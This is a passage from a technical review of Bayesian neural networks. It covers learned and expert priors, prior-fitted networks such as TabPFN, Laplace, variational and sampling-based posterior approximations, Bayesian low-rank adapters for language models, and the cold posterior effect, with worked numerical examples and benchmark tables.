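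If the prior is a Gaussian process and the approximation is good, the result is close to ordinary Gaussian process regression. In *Amortising Inference and Meta-Learning Priors in Neural Networks*, Rochussen and Fortuin (2026) treat this as a serious objection, because a network that imitates a Gaussian process loses the learned features that made it attractive, as in the infinite-width limit. The network still has practical advantages. Coker and colleagues note that it may need less computation on new inputs, and that each draw from its posterior is an explicit function that other software can use.

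### Beliefs about single values or about the labels

Sometimes an expert has a prediction for every input but no view on smoothness. A biophysical model, for example, may estimate the stability of any protein without data from the laboratory. Nisonoff and colleagues combine such predictions with those of a Bayesian neural network at each input separately. If the network predicts m₁ with variance v₁ and the expert model predicts m₂ with variance v₂, the combined prediction is

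(m₁/v₁ + m₂/v₂) / (1/v₁ + 1/v₂)

Suppose the expert model predicts 1 with variance 1. Far from the training data, the network predicts 5 with variance 4, so the combined prediction is 1.8, with 80% of the weight on the expert model. If the network also predicts 5 near the data, but with variance 0.1, the combined prediction is 4.6, with 9% of the weight on the expert model. These weights show how much each prediction depends on prior knowledge, which is rare among these methods.

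The formula depends on the network's own estimate of its epistemic uncertainty, so a network that is wrong and overconfident will override the expert. Nisonoff and colleagues acknowledge this, but they found existing estimates good enough to improve predictions of protein properties. Even a constant prior of zero helped, because proteins with many mutations rarely fold into a stable shape.

An analyst may know how hard a classification task is. Raj and colleagues let the analyst specify how the predicted probabilities should spread over the dataset, and treat this specification as an extra observation. With two classes, the distribution Beta(0.5, 0.5) expresses the belief that most cases are clear, since it puts 41% of the predictions below 0.1 or above 0.9. Beta(5, 5) puts only 0.2% there, which suits a task with many ambiguous cases. Analysts can use this method to directly correct the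 belief about noisy labels that Adlam, Snoek and Smith found implicit in common weight priors. Raj and colleagues report better calibration and robustness in many of their tests on images and text, especially with corrupted images or classes of unequal size.

### Using an earlier task's weights as the prior

When no expert can state a prior, an earlier dataset may supply one. Under Bayes' rule, the posterior from one batch of data is the prior for the next. In the one-weight example, the posterior was N(1, 1/2). Suppose a second task gives one observation, y = 3 at x = 1, with the same noise. If the weight is the same in both tasks, the new posterior is N(1.67, 0.33).

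The weight in the new task may only be similar to the weight in the first, however. An analyst can allow for this by widening the old posterior before using it as the new prior. With ten times the variance, the prior is N(1, 5) and the new posterior is N(2.67, 0.83), whose mean is much closer to the new observation. A reader can see from the widening factor how far the analyst trusts the first task.

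Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues applied this idea to large networks in 2022. According to Rochussen and Fortuin, they used the approximate posterior from a large pretraining task as the prior when fine-tuning the network on later tasks. Ordinary fine-tuning uses the pretrained weights only as a starting point, and they do not appear in the loss. A Gaussian prior with the pretrained weights w₀ as its mean and variance s² adds the penalty |w − w₀|²/(2s²) to the loss throughout training. If the prior also has a covariance from the first task, the penalty is larger for changes that would have harmed performance on that task.

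In 2025, Villecroze and colleagues learned a prior for only the last layer's weights. This makes the problem much smaller and fits the common practice of reusing a network's early layers and replacing its final one.

A prior of this kind is hard to examine directly because its mean is a list of all the network's weights, but a person can still examine the data and task it was learned from. If the network learned from photographs of everyday objects, its prior favours features that distinguish those objects, and a radiologist can ask whether those features matter in an X-ray.

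### Learning a prior from many related datasets

Fortuin argues that no single prior can be best for every task, because the no-free-lunch theorem states that no learning algorithm is better than all others on every problem. A researcher who has many datasets of the same kind, such as rainfall maps from thousands of different days, can use them to learn which prior suits that kind of task.

Rochussen and Fortuin built a model for this purpose, the Bayesian neural network process. Its prior is a Gaussian over the network's weights, with means and covariances that training adjusts. Correlations are allowed only among the weights that feed the same unit. For a given dataset, the model computes an approximate posterior one layer at a time:

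1. A small auxiliary network reads each training example and outputs, for every unit in the layer, an artificial target value and a noise level.
2. With these targets, finding the layer's weights is a linear regression. Its posterior has an exact formula, like that of the one-weight model.
3. The model draws weights from this posterior, computes the layer's outputs and moves on to the next layer. The last layer uses the real outputs as its targets.

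During training, the model receives part of each dataset and predicts the rest. One term of the training objective measures how well it predicts the rest, and the other, the standard variational inference objective on the part it received, favours accurate posteriors. Training adjusts the auxiliary networks and the prior together, over all the datasets.

In one test, the datasets were 100,000 noisy samples from sawtooth functions, which rise steadily and then drop suddenly. The network had two hidden layers of 64 units. Functions drawn from the learned prior looked almost the same as real sawtooths. An ordinary Gaussian weight prior would hardly ever produce such a function.

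In a second test, Rochussen and Fortuin treated each of 60,000 handwritten digits from MNIST as a separate dataset, in which the input is a pixel's position and the output is its brightness. Many draws from the learned prior were recognisable digits. Because each draw is a function of position, they could evaluate it on a 100 × 100 grid, although the training images were only 28 × 28.

These results can be compatible with the finding of Ghorbanian and colleagues that correlations between weights are essential, even though the learned prior leaves out all correlations between units. Ghorbanian and colleagues fitted networks to functions, measured the weights and then deleted the correlations, whereas Rochussen and Fortuin searched for a prior that works without most of them. A good prior with few correlations can exist even if deleting them from another prior ruins it.

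The rainfall experiment tested whether a good prior makes the choice of inference method unimportant. Its data covered an area of central Europe at about 7,300 points in time between 2010 and 2019. The network predicted rainfall from longitude, latitude and temperature. In 16 test cases, the researchers withheld all measurements from Switzerland, so predictions there depended heavily on the prior. They ran six inference methods on the rainfall data and on three kinds of artificial data, using each method with both a standard prior and the learned one.

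The learned prior almost always improved the predictions, but the methods still differed considerably when they all used it. Rochussen and Fortuin therefore conclude that accurate inference remains necessary. This matters for the debate over whether poor results from Bayesian networks come from bad priors or bad approximations, because improving the prior helped but was not enough on its own.

A learned prior can also overfit. In one test, the only training datasets were measurements of male and female abalone (a shellfish), and the task was to predict the ages of infant abalone. A fully learned prior did worse than one that was 80% learned and 20% standard. In a test with ten datasets of gene activity in cells, the best learned share was 50%. The method also takes a lot of computation for wide networks, and it doesn't help someone with only one dataset.

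A standard weight prior has one number to set, its variance. The learned prior for the sawtooth network has about 140,000, so nobody can judge it by reading its formula. Instead, people can sample functions from it and plot them next to real ones, as Rochussen and Fortuin did. A plot can expose an obvious failure, such as a sawtooth with rounded teeth, but it can easily miss a rare one.

### Writing the prior as a program that generates data

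A prior-fitted network does not need a formula for the prior at all. It needs a program that produces artificial datasets. The network is a transformer, the architecture behind large language models, and it learns to make predictions for a whole dataset at once. Each round of training has four steps:

1. The program generates a dataset at random.
2. The training code hides the outputs of some examples.
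3. The transformer reads the remaining examples, along with the inputs of the hidden ones, and outputs a probability distribution q for each hidden output.
4. The code computes the loss −log q(y\*), where y\* is the true hidden output, and adjusts the transformer's weights to lower it.

After many rounds of training, the weights stay fixed. A user supplies a real dataset with some unlabelled inputs, and the transformer predicts their labels in one forward pass, without training on that dataset.

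This procedure approximates Bayesian inference because of what the loss measures. For a visible dataset D and a new input x\*, let p be the exact posterior predictive distribution under the program. The average loss is then

(entropy of p) + KL(p, q)

The transformer can't change the first term, which measures how unpredictable the answer is. The second term is zero only if q equals p. So the loss is lowest when the network outputs the exact posterior predictive for every dataset.

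For example, suppose the program for the one-weight model draws w from N(0, 1), then generates y = w + noise at x = 1 and y\* = 3w + noise at x = 3. Among the simulated datasets in which y is very close to 2, the values of y\* have a mean of 3 and a variance of 5.5, as Bayes' rule gives. A network that learns to predict y\* from y in these simulations therefore learns the Bayesian prediction without anyone computing a posterior over w.

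The best-known prior-fitted network is TabPFN, which makes predictions for tables such as medical or financial records. Hollmann and colleagues introduced it in 2023 and published its second version in *Nature* in 2025. According to Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026), a technical report from the company that develops it, the second version was the first model of its kind to beat carefully tuned gradient-boosted trees on standard benchmarks. These large collections of decision trees had been the default method for tables for decades. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) describes the newest version, from September 2026, and gives these limits:

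| Version | Year | Maximum rows | Maximum columns | Weights in the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2023 | 1,000 | 100 | 26 million |
| 2 | 2025 | 10,000 | 500 | 7 million |
| 2.5 | 2025 | 100,000 | 2,000 | 11 million |
| 3 | 2026 | 1,000,000 | 2,000 | 53 million |
| 3.5 | 2026 | 1,000,000 | 6,000 | 220 million |

The strongest variant of TabPFN-3.5 ranks first of 89 methods on TabArena, a benchmark of 51 datasets, and beats the best method that is not a pretrained table model in 96% of comparisons. The standard variant ranks first of 52 on ScoringBench, which scores the whole predicted distribution and so comes closer to testing the posterior predictive. Tuned ensembles of conventional networks still do better on very large tables and on some tables where the test data come from a later period or a different group. *Accurate predictions of properties of energetic materials with tabular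 foundation models* (2026) applies versions 3 and 3.5 to explosives and similar compounds, and reports that TabPFN took a fraction of the time needed to tune and fit a popular tree method.

### What the TabPFN program assumes

To generate a table for TabPFN-3, Prior Labs' program first picks a random size. It then generates a random graph of variables, with arrows from causes to effects and no loops. Variables without causes get random values, and the program computes every other variable from its causes using randomly chosen formulas and noise. Finally, it selects some variables as columns and one as the target, and processes the finished table. The graph and formulas form a structural causal model, which expresses the belief that the columns of real tables come from chains of causes.

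*Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) notes that the first version also generated data from Bayesian neural networks, so one of the simulators was a weight prior of the kind described in the previous section.

People can discuss and edit a program like this much more easily than a distribution over weights. For example, TabPFN-2.5 had trouble with rapid oscillations, so Prior Labs changed the program's formulas for producing waves, and TabPFN-3 handled rapid oscillations well. For version 3.5, they generated more tables in which the test rows come from a different group than the training rows, and results on such data improved. The transformer also changed in both releases, so we can't credit all of the improvements to the prior.

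The knowledge in this program is about tables in general. An engineer who knows that stiffness rises with fibre content can't add that fact when using TabPFN, and would have to write a new simulator and train another network on its output. Outsiders also depend on what the developers publish. The report on version 3.5 describes that version's changes to the program in one paragraph, and the release consists of the trained weights and the code that runs them. Another variant, Real-TabPFN, was trained further on real tables, so part of its prior exists only in its weights.

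The inference is harder to inspect than the program. A Gaussian process uses a formula that anyone can check line by line, while TabPFN-3.5 computes its answer with 220 million learned weights. For a simple simulator like the one-weight model, a person can compare the network's output with the exact answer. No exact answer is available for TabPFN's program, so people have to test TabPFN's predictions on real tables.

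Users can also test whether the model has properties that exact inference would have. For example, reordering the columns should not change a prediction under a prior that treats all columns alike. TabPFN-3.5 processes columns in groups of three that depend on their order, so its predictions can change. By default, it averages eight runs on differently arranged copies of the table. Users can also estimate how much each column contributed to a prediction with Shapley values. Prior Labs reports that this takes about one second per prediction with TabPFN-3 for a table of 200,000 rows and 500 columns. Shapley values describe how the output depends on the columns, but not how the transformer computed it.

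## How is the posterior approximated in networks with millions of weights?

A prior-fitted network makes predictions without computing a posterior over its weights. Other Bayesian neural networks need that posterior, and the first difficulty is its size. Even a Gaussian posterior has a mean for every weight and a covariance for every pair of weights. With 10 million weights, the covariance matrix has 10¹⁴ entries and takes up about 400 terabytes at 4 bytes each, compared with 40 megabytes for the weights themselves. Duffield, Donatella and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Bayesian Learning with posteriors*, add that inverting such a matrix or sampling from the Gaussian often takes time proportional to the cube of the number of weights, which here means about 10²¹ operations.

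The posterior of a neural network isn't Gaussian, as an example with two weights shows. Take the network f(x) = uvx, with an N(0, 1) prior on each weight and noise of variance 0.01. Suppose we observe y = 2 at x = 1. Every pair with uv = 2 fits perfectly, including (1, 2), (2, 1), (4, 0.5) and (−1, −2). The posterior is therefore concentrated in two narrow, curved bands, one where both weights are positive and one where both are negative.

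Approximate inference replaces the exact posterior with something a computer can handle. Each method below does this differently and makes its own characteristic error.

### The Laplace approximation

The Laplace approximation fits a Gaussian to the posterior around its highest point:

1. Train the network with weight decay to find the most probable weights, ŵ.
2. Compute the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of −log p(w | D) at ŵ. It measures how sharply the posterior falls away in each direction.
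3. Use N(ŵ, H⁻¹) as the posterior.
4. To make a prediction, draw several sets of weights from this Gaussian and average the outputs.

For the one-weight model, −log p(w | D) is (w − 1)² plus a constant. Its second derivative is 2, so the method gives a variance of 1/2, which is exact. For the two-weight network, one of the two peaks is at u = v = 1.41. H has 200 on its diagonal and 198 off it, which gives a standard deviation of 0.05 across the band and 0.71 along it. But the band curves away from the Gaussian's straight long axis. Moving one standard deviation along that axis leads to u = 1.91 and v = 0.91, whose product is 1.74. This is 2.6 standard deviations of the noise below the observed value of 2, so many of the sampled networks fit the data badly.

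David (2025), in *Tubular Riemannian Laplace Approximations for Bayesian Neural Networks*, describes the same mismatch in deep networks. He addresses it by tracing the band step by step from ŵ and drawing samples around the resulting curve. On ResNet-18, an image classifier with 11 million weights, he reports calibration as good as a deep ensemble's with a fifth of the training compute.

An older remedy replaces the network with its linear approximation at ŵ. The output for x then has the distribution N(f(x, ŵ), JᵀH⁻¹J), where J lists the output's derivative with respect to each weight. For the two-weight network at x = 1, this gives a mean of 1.99 and a standard deviation of 0.10, which is about right.

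Large networks also need a cheaper H. Most software first swaps the Hessian for the Gauss–Newton matrix, which needs only first derivatives of the network, and then simplifies it in one of three ways:

- The diagonal version keeps one variance per weight, or 40 megabytes for 10 million weights. In the two-weight network, it gives each weight a variance of 1/200, whereas the full matrix gives 1/4, and it loses the information that u must fall when v rises.
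- The Kronecker-factored version stores two small matrices for each layer, one describing the layer's inputs and one describing the gradients at its outputs. Multiplying every entry of one by every entry of the other approximates the layer's part of H. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this takes 2 million entries in place of 10¹². It ignores correlations between layers, so it does no better than the diagonal version on the two-weight network, where u and v belong to different layers.
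- The last-layer version treats every other layer as certain. The last layer of a ResNet-18 with ten classes has 5,130 weights, so even a full covariance matrix takes only about 105 megabytes. This version leaves out any uncertainty about the features that the earlier layers compute.

The method is attractive mainly because it starts from an ordinary trained network. According to Duffield and colleagues, the diagonal version needs only one more pass through the training data. Prediction is slower, because each sampled set of weights requires a separate run of the network. Rodemann, Marquard and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Supervised Laplace Approximation for Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification*, avoid this sampling in regression problems. They add the network's own prediction to the training data and calculate how much the likelihood, the prior term and the curvature change. A large change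 indicates an uncertain prediction. They report better calibration than the classical Laplace approximation on a wide range of regression tasks.

### Variational inference

Variational inference chooses a family of simple distributions q and searches it for the member that maximises

L(q) = E_q[log p(D | w)] − KL(q(w), p(w))

This is the objective from the previous section (average log-likelihood minus divergence from the prior), now stated over weights instead of functions. It works because

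log p(D) = L(q) + KL(q(w), p(w | D))

The left side does not depend on q, so raising L(q) lowers the divergence between q and the posterior by the same amount, without any need to compute the posterior itself.

In the most common family, called mean-field, every weight has an independent Gaussian with its own mean m and standard deviation s. Each training step has four parts:

1. Draw a standard Gaussian number ε for each weight and set w = m + sε.
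2. Compute the loss of this network on a mini-batch, a small random subset of the training data.
3. Add the divergence from the prior N(0, τ²), which for each weight is log(τ/s) + (s² + m²)/(2τ²) − 1/2.
4. Adjust every m and s to lower the total.

The term m²/(2τ²) is ordinary weight decay, and log(τ/s) stops the standard deviations from shrinking to zero. The method stores two numbers per weight, or 80 megabytes for 10 million weights.

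Its approximation is typically too narrow. The divergence is large wherever q puts probability and the posterior has little, so a q without correlations has to shrink until it fits inside the band. The best mean-field q for the two-weight network's Laplace Gaussian also gives each weight a variance of 1/200. A single Gaussian can also cover only one region of high posterior probability, even when there are several.

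IVON, an optimiser that Shen and colleagues published in 2024, is the strongest evidence that variational inference is practical for large networks, which many researchers had long doubted. Adam, the standard training algorithm, keeps a running average for each weight to set the size of its steps. IVON instead keeps a running estimate of the curvature, derives each weight's variance from it, and computes every gradient at randomly perturbed weights. It needs almost the same amount of computation as Adam, and Shen and colleagues reported that it matched or beat Adam when they trained ResNets and the language model GPT-2 from scratch. Its posterior is still mean-field, so it doesn't capture correlations between weights.

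### Dropout at test time and deep ensembles

Dropout is a training technique that sets a random subset of a network's units to zero at each step. Engineers normally switch it off for prediction. In 2016, Gal and Ghahramani proposed leaving it on, running the network several times and averaging the outputs. They showed that this can be read as a form of variational inference in which each sample from q is the network with random parts deleted. The method needs no extra memory and no change to training.

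Dropout's weakness is that its rate largely fixes the spread of the predictions, however much data there is. Suppose we train the one-weight model with a dropout rate of 0.1 and the usual weight decay. At x = 3, dropout gives an epistemic variance of 0.9 after one observation of 2, and 3.2 after a hundred observations that average 2. The exact posterior gives 4.5 and 0.09. Unless someone retunes the rate, the dropout variance in this example grows with more data when it should shrink almost to zero.

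The storage a deep ensemble needs, and the compute for training and prediction, grow in proportion to the number of networks. The networks usually settle in different regions of the posterior, which a single Gaussian can't cover, but the ensemble represents each region by only one point. The posterior of the one-weight model has only one region, so every network ends at w = 1 and the ensemble's estimate of epistemic uncertainty is zero.

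### Sampling with noisy gradients

A sampler moves through the space of weights and collects the settings it visits. If it spends time in each region in proportion to the posterior probability there, these settings are draws from the posterior, and no one has to assume a shape for it. The simplest version for large datasets, stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics, repeats the update

w ← w + (ε/2) g + √ε ξ

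Here g is the mini-batch estimate of the gradient of log p(w | D), ε is the step size, and ξ is Gaussian noise drawn anew at each step. Without ξ, this is ordinary training with weight decay. Duffield and colleagues use this connection to turn a deep ensemble into a set of parallel samplers that converge on the posterior, by adding the right amount of noise to each member's training.

Two errors remain at any practical step size. The first comes from moving in finite steps. In the one-weight model with an exact gradient, the update settles at a variance of 1/(2 − ε), which is 0.526 for ε = 0.1, instead of the true 0.5. Smaller steps reduce this error but explore more slowly. The second comes from the random choice of mini-batches, which adds noise that the formula leaves out. Later samplers add momentum, or alternate between large steps that find new regions and small steps that explore them.

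Sommer, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?*, try to use the second error. Their sampler moves the weights at constant speed, with mini-batch noise as its only source of randomness. They prove that, in the limit of small steps, this leaves the posterior intact if the noise is equally strong in all directions, but distorts it otherwise. Real mini-batch noise is uneven, so they estimate its strength for each weight and rescale the weights accordingly. On an elongated Gaussian with correlated noise, rescaling cut their measure of squared bias from 0.50 to 0.06, compared with 0.0001 for a sampler that used exact gradients. The full method, pSMILE, also reverses any step with an unusually large numerical error. Without these reversals, it fails on large networks.

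### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo as a yardstick

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo avoids both errors by using the whole dataset at every step and checking its own work:

1. Give the weights a random momentum.
2. Simulate their motion, like that of a ball rolling over the surface −log p(w | D), in many small "leapfrog" steps. Each step needs a gradient over all the training data.
3. Compute how much the total energy has changed, ΔE. It would be zero if the simulation were exact.
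4. Accept the new weights with probability min(1, exp(−ΔE)), and otherwise keep the old ones.

The last step corrects for the finite step size, so the samples follow the exact posterior if the sampler runs for long enough. Neal used this method on his small networks in the 1990s. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) ran it on modern network designs in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* They wanted to find out what the faster methods were approximating, and did not propose this method for practical use.

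Their main network was a ResNet-20, which has only about 270,000 weights, trained on 40,960 images from CIFAR-10. They recommend simulating for a time of πα/2, where α is the prior's standard deviation. With a prior variance of 1/5, this time is 0.702, so a step size of 0.00001 requires 70,248 leapfrog steps per sample. They could not simply take larger steps, because a step size five times larger cut the acceptance rate from 72% to 46%. They ran three chains (independent runs from different starts) of 290 samples each and discarded the first 50 from each. This took about 61 million passes through the training data, spread over 512 of Google's TPU chips.

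To check convergence, Izmailov and colleagues used the statistic R̂, which compares the variance of all the chains' samples combined to the variance within each chain. It is close to 1 when the chains sample similar values. R̂ was below 1.1 for about 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10 test images and for 98% of those on a second task, classifying film reviews. Most individual weights also had a low R̂, but for some it was very high, so the chains were sampling those weights from different distributions. One likely reason is that different settings of the weights can compute the same function, as (1, 2) and (−1, −2) do in the two-weight network. The samples are therefore much better evidence about predictions than about particular weights.

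Izmailov and colleagues used the predictions from these samples as a reference and measured how closely methods that need less computation reproduced them. Agreement is the share of test images on which a method and the reference predict the same class. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between their class probabilities, averaged over the images.

| Method | Accuracy | Agreement with reference | Total variation |
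|---|---|---|---|
| One Hamiltonian chain against the other two | 89.6% | 94.0% | 0.074 |
| Langevin sampling with momentum and cyclical steps | 89.6% | 92.7% | 0.099 |
| Langevin sampling with momentum | 89.4% | 92.0% | 0.109 |
| Langevin sampling | 89.3% | 91.5% | 0.110 |
| Deep ensemble of 50 networks | 88.5% | 91.5% | 0.115 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 86.5% | 88.8% | 0.136 |
| One ordinary network | 83.4% | 85.5% | 0.190 |

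The first row is a realistic ceiling, because even two groups of Hamiltonian samples disagree on 6% of the images. The best of the cheap samplers equals the reference chain in accuracy but still predicts a different class for 7% of the images, so good accuracy does not prove that a method has found the posterior. The deep ensemble, which many people regard as non-Bayesian, comes much closer to the reference than mean-field variational inference does. (Izmailov and colleagues write that it also beats the two simpler samplers on total variation, but their own figures put it slightly behind.)

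### Does sampling now cost about as much as training?

In their May 2026 position paper, *The Time for Sampling Is Now!*, Sommer and Rügamer argue that sampling has become fast enough to be practical. They write that once each chain has a good starting point, sampling takes about as long as the training that found it, whereas older methods and software took 10 or 100 times as long. Sampling is faster now because it starts from trained networks, runs several chains in parallel and leaves out the accept-or-reject step. That step would reject nearly every move in a large network, and Sommer and Rügamer think leaving it out causes less error than having too few samples.

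They support the argument with results from three studies:

| Network and task | Weights sampled | Measure | Baseline | Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 11.2 million | Log predictive density (higher is better) | −0.30, deep ensemble | −0.26 |
| | | Accuracy | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Vision transformer, Imagenette photographs | 22 million | Log predictive density (higher is better) | −0.99, deep ensemble | −0.77 |
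| | | Accuracy | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Wide convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 73 million | Negative log-likelihood (lower is better) | 0.56, averaged weights | 0.31 |
| | | Calibration error (lower is better) | 0.014 | 0.005 |
| Llama 3 language model, detecting unfamiliar text | 218 million of 8 billion | AUROC, a detection score (higher is better) | 0.80, ordinary training | 0.95 |
| | | Loss on English text (lower is better) | 4.20 | 4.40 |

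Sampling improves the probabilities much more than the accuracy. For the vision transformer, the typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct class rises from 37% to 46%, while the accuracy hardly changes. The Llama baseline, however, had a lower loss than the sampled model (4.20 against 4.40), which means that the sampled model gave the correct next piece of text about 18% less probability. The baseline was easy to beat at detecting unfamiliar text, because ordinary training produces a single set of weights, which gives no estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

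The first two networks come from the pSMILE study by Sommer, Rügamer and three colleagues. In the study's full results, an older sampler with cyclical steps scored slightly higher than pSMILE on ResNet-18 in both accuracy (91.40% against 91.35%) and log predictive density, so the ResNet-18 result supports sampling in general more than the new algorithm. On the vision transformer, pSMILE did better than the older sampler.

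Samplers that start from a trained network may also explore only its surroundings. The 73-million-weight result comes from Paulin and colleagues, who make this restriction explicit in *Sampling from Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors with Symmetric Minibatch Splitting Langevin Dynamics* (2024). They average the weights over the last few passes of training to get a centre w\*, then add the penalty |w − w\*|²/(2ρ²), with ρ = 0.14 in one test. This has the same form as a Gaussian prior centred on w\*, but w\* was learned from the same data. Anyone inspecting such a model's assumptions would have to consider this penalty as well as the stated prior. Within the restricted region, the chains converged well. In tests on clothing, faces and chest X-rays, ensembles of these samplers were slightly more accurate and much better calibrated than ordinary ensembles of the same size.

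### The case for optimisation

When sampling takes about as much computation as training, the total is about double, because the networks have to be trained first. Paulin and colleagues trained for 20 passes through the data and sampled for 40, so the total was three times the computation of training alone. IVON needs a single run that takes nearly the same computation as ordinary training. Sommer and Rügamer report that the pSMILE sampler beat variational inference and the Laplace approximation on ResNet-18, but their table has no comparison with IVON.

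Prediction is a bigger problem for sampling. Every stored sample is a complete network that must process each new input, so Izmailov and colleagues, who kept 720 samples, need 720 runs per image. Sommer and Rügamer estimate that a modern sampled network can take up to 1,000 times as long to use as an ordinary one, even with the work divided among ten processor cores. They call this the key practical bottleneck and want researchers to find ways to compress many samples into a few informative ones. A variational posterior needs only twice the storage of a single network's weights, and a user can choose how many networks to draw from it or use the mean alone.

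Defenders of optimisation also point out that no one can be sure a sampler has converged. Sommer and Rügamer concede this for large networks and call sampling an approximation too, but they argue that a flexible approximation still predicts better than a rigid one. On a small regression problem with a network of three 16-unit layers, matching a single chain of 1,000 samples took an ensemble of 35 networks.

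These results make sampling a reasonable choice for networks with up to tens of millions of weights when good probabilities matter more than fast predictions. Optimisation-based methods are still better when predictions have to be fast or the network is much larger.

### Language models: a posterior over a small part

For a model with billions of weights, people usually give a distribution to a small part of the network and keep the rest fixed. In the Llama 3 experiment, the 218 million sampled weights are as many as one of the model's 32 layers contains. The more common choice is a low-rank adapter, a small addition to a layer that engineers already use for fine-tuning. If the layer has the pretrained weight matrix W₀, the adapted layer computes

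(W₀ + BA)h

where h is the layer's input. W₀ stays frozen, and A and B are thin matrices that share a small dimension r, the rank. *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) gives the number of trainable weights as r times the sum of the layer's inputs and outputs. A layer with 4,096 of each and r = 8 has 65,536, compared with 16.8 million in W₀. A Bayesian adapter puts a prior and a posterior on A, B or both, and averages predictions over that posterior.

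Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, compared the main methods on Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion weights for text and 2 to 8 billion for text with images. Besides dropout and ensembles of adapters, they tested four methods designed for this purpose:

- Laplace-LoRA trains an ordinary adapter and fits a Kronecker-factored Gaussian around it.
- BLoB uses mean-field variational inference on A and learns a single value for each entry of B. In the layer above, it has 32,768 variances.
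- ScalaBL inserts a vector of r random numbers between B and A, so the same layer has only 8 variances.
- TFB takes a trained adapter and adds noise of a single strength, which it raises until performance on a set of examples drops by more than a chosen tolerance. The tolerance therefore sets the width of the posterior.

The priors in these methods encode little information about the task. BLoB, for instance, places a standard Gaussian prior on A but none on B. The prior favours small values in A, but training can offset this by enlarging B.

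On a small version of Winogrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy from 51% to 76%, but the negative log-likelihood got worse, from 1.66 to 2.61. The model was far too confident when it was wrong. The Bayesian adapters gave better probabilities than ordinary fine-tuning with so little training data, but the difference disappeared as the training set grew.

Temperature scaling, a much simpler method, was often just as good. It divides a trained model's raw scores by one number, chosen on validation data, to make its probabilities more or less extreme. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions common in earlier studies, it was competitive with BLoB and TFB at every model size. Samplawski and colleagues conclude that someone who only wants a well-calibrated classifier is probably better off with temperature scaling.

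The Bayesian adapters had a clearer advantage when the model's uncertainty was used to choose which examples to label next. Each method started with 10 labelled examples and repeatedly picked 10 more from a pool of graphs to be matched with their equations. Every Bayesian method except Laplace-LoRA reached a better log-likelihood than the non-Bayesian ones, and ScalaBL did especially well. Laplace-LoRA also needed far more memory than the others as the models grew. The sampling methods needed no more memory than a single adapter, but they ran the whole model ten times for each prediction.

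Other designs from 2026 change the form of the distribution. *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) makes both A and B random and allows distributions more flexible than a Gaussian. *BaLoRA* (2026) gives larger weights proportionally more noise while keeping the mean output equal to that of an ordinary adapter. A user who needs only the mean can merge the adapter into W₀ and make predictions with no extra computation. *BaRA* (2026) lets the rank vary with the input.

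Sommer and Rügamer consider the benefit of Bayesian adapters clearest when a language model acts as a classifier, for example in sorting patients by urgency. In open-ended writing, where many continuations are acceptable, they say it is still unclear what epistemic uncertainty about the weights adds. Because all these adapters freeze W₀, their posteriors describe only uncertainty about what the model learned during fine-tuning. If the model learned a false statement in pretraining and the fine-tuning data don't cover it, every sample from the posterior can repeat the statement with the same confidence.

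## Does following Bayes' rule exactly give better predictions?

If the prior and the likelihood are right, no method predicts better on average than the exact posterior. For real networks, researchers choose both largely by convention. In 2020, Wenzel and colleagues reported that two Bayesian networks predicted worse than ordinary networks when they followed Bayes' rule, and better when the posterior was made narrower than the rule prescribes. They called this the cold posterior effect. Later work found several causes, most of them in the assumptions people use with Bayes' rule.

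### What temperature changes

A posterior with temperature T is

p_T(w | D) ∝ (p(D | w) p(w))^(1/T)

The ordinary posterior has T = 1, and a cold posterior has T below 1. At T = 1/10 the posterior is raised to the power 10, so the prior and each observation count ten times. In the one-weight example, N(1, 1/2) becomes N(1, 1/20), which has the same mean and a tenth of the variance. As T approaches zero, the probability concentrates on the most probable weights, which ordinary training with weight decay is meant to find. To sample from a cold posterior with Langevin dynamics, a programmer only has to multiply the variance of the added noise by T.

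Some researchers cool only the likelihood. With a Gaussian prior this makes little difference, because cooling both the likelihood and the prior with a prior variance of τ² gives the same posterior as cooling only the likelihood with a prior variance of Tτ².

Cooling should make predictions worse when the prior, the likelihood and the inference are all correct. In the earlier series of one-weight problems, where the N(0, 1) prior was correct, cooling to T = 1/10 lowered the share of outcomes inside the 95% intervals from 95% to about 69%. If cooling reliably helps, at least one of the three must be wrong.

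Suppose the noise variance is 0.1 but the analyst's likelihood assumes it is 1. Given the observation y = 2 at x = 1, the correct posterior is N(1.82, 0.09), but the analyst gets N(1, 0.5). Raising the assumed likelihood to the power 10 reduces its noise variance to 0.1 and gives exactly the correct posterior.

### The experiments that raised the question

Wenzel and colleagues sampled from the posteriors of two networks, a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and a CNN-LSTM on IMDB film reviews. The CNN-LSTM had convolutional and recurrent layers and classified each review as positive or negative. Every weight in both networks had the prior N(0, 1).

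At a temperature of T = 1, the image classifier classified 88.2% of test images correctly, compared with 92.2% for ordinary training. Its accuracy and predicted probabilities improved clearly once T fell below 1/10. The benefit lasted down to T = 1/10,000, where the averaged samples outperformed the ordinary network. The text classifier did best at temperatures between about 0.01 and 0.2. Lowering the temperature also improved both classifiers' calibration.

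The ordinary networks had two advantages in this comparison. The image baseline used tuned weight decay, which implies a much smaller prior variance than 1. For the film reviews, the researchers reported the baseline's best test result from any point in training. But neither advantage explains why cooling helped the Bayesian networks.

Inaccurate sampling could have explained it, so Wenzel and colleagues checked their sampler in several ways:

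- The sampler gives the weights a momentum whose correct distribution is known. About 99% of the momentum readings for the image network fell within their 99% ranges, as they should, and 95% did for the text network.
- On artificial data generated from the prior, where T = 1 has to be best on average, small networks did best at T = 1. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo gave nearly the same results.
- Changing the size of the mini-batches left the best temperature below 1.
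- Extrapolating to infinitely many samples lowered the image network's test loss at T = 1 from about 0.36 to 0.34, which was still worse than the cold posteriors.

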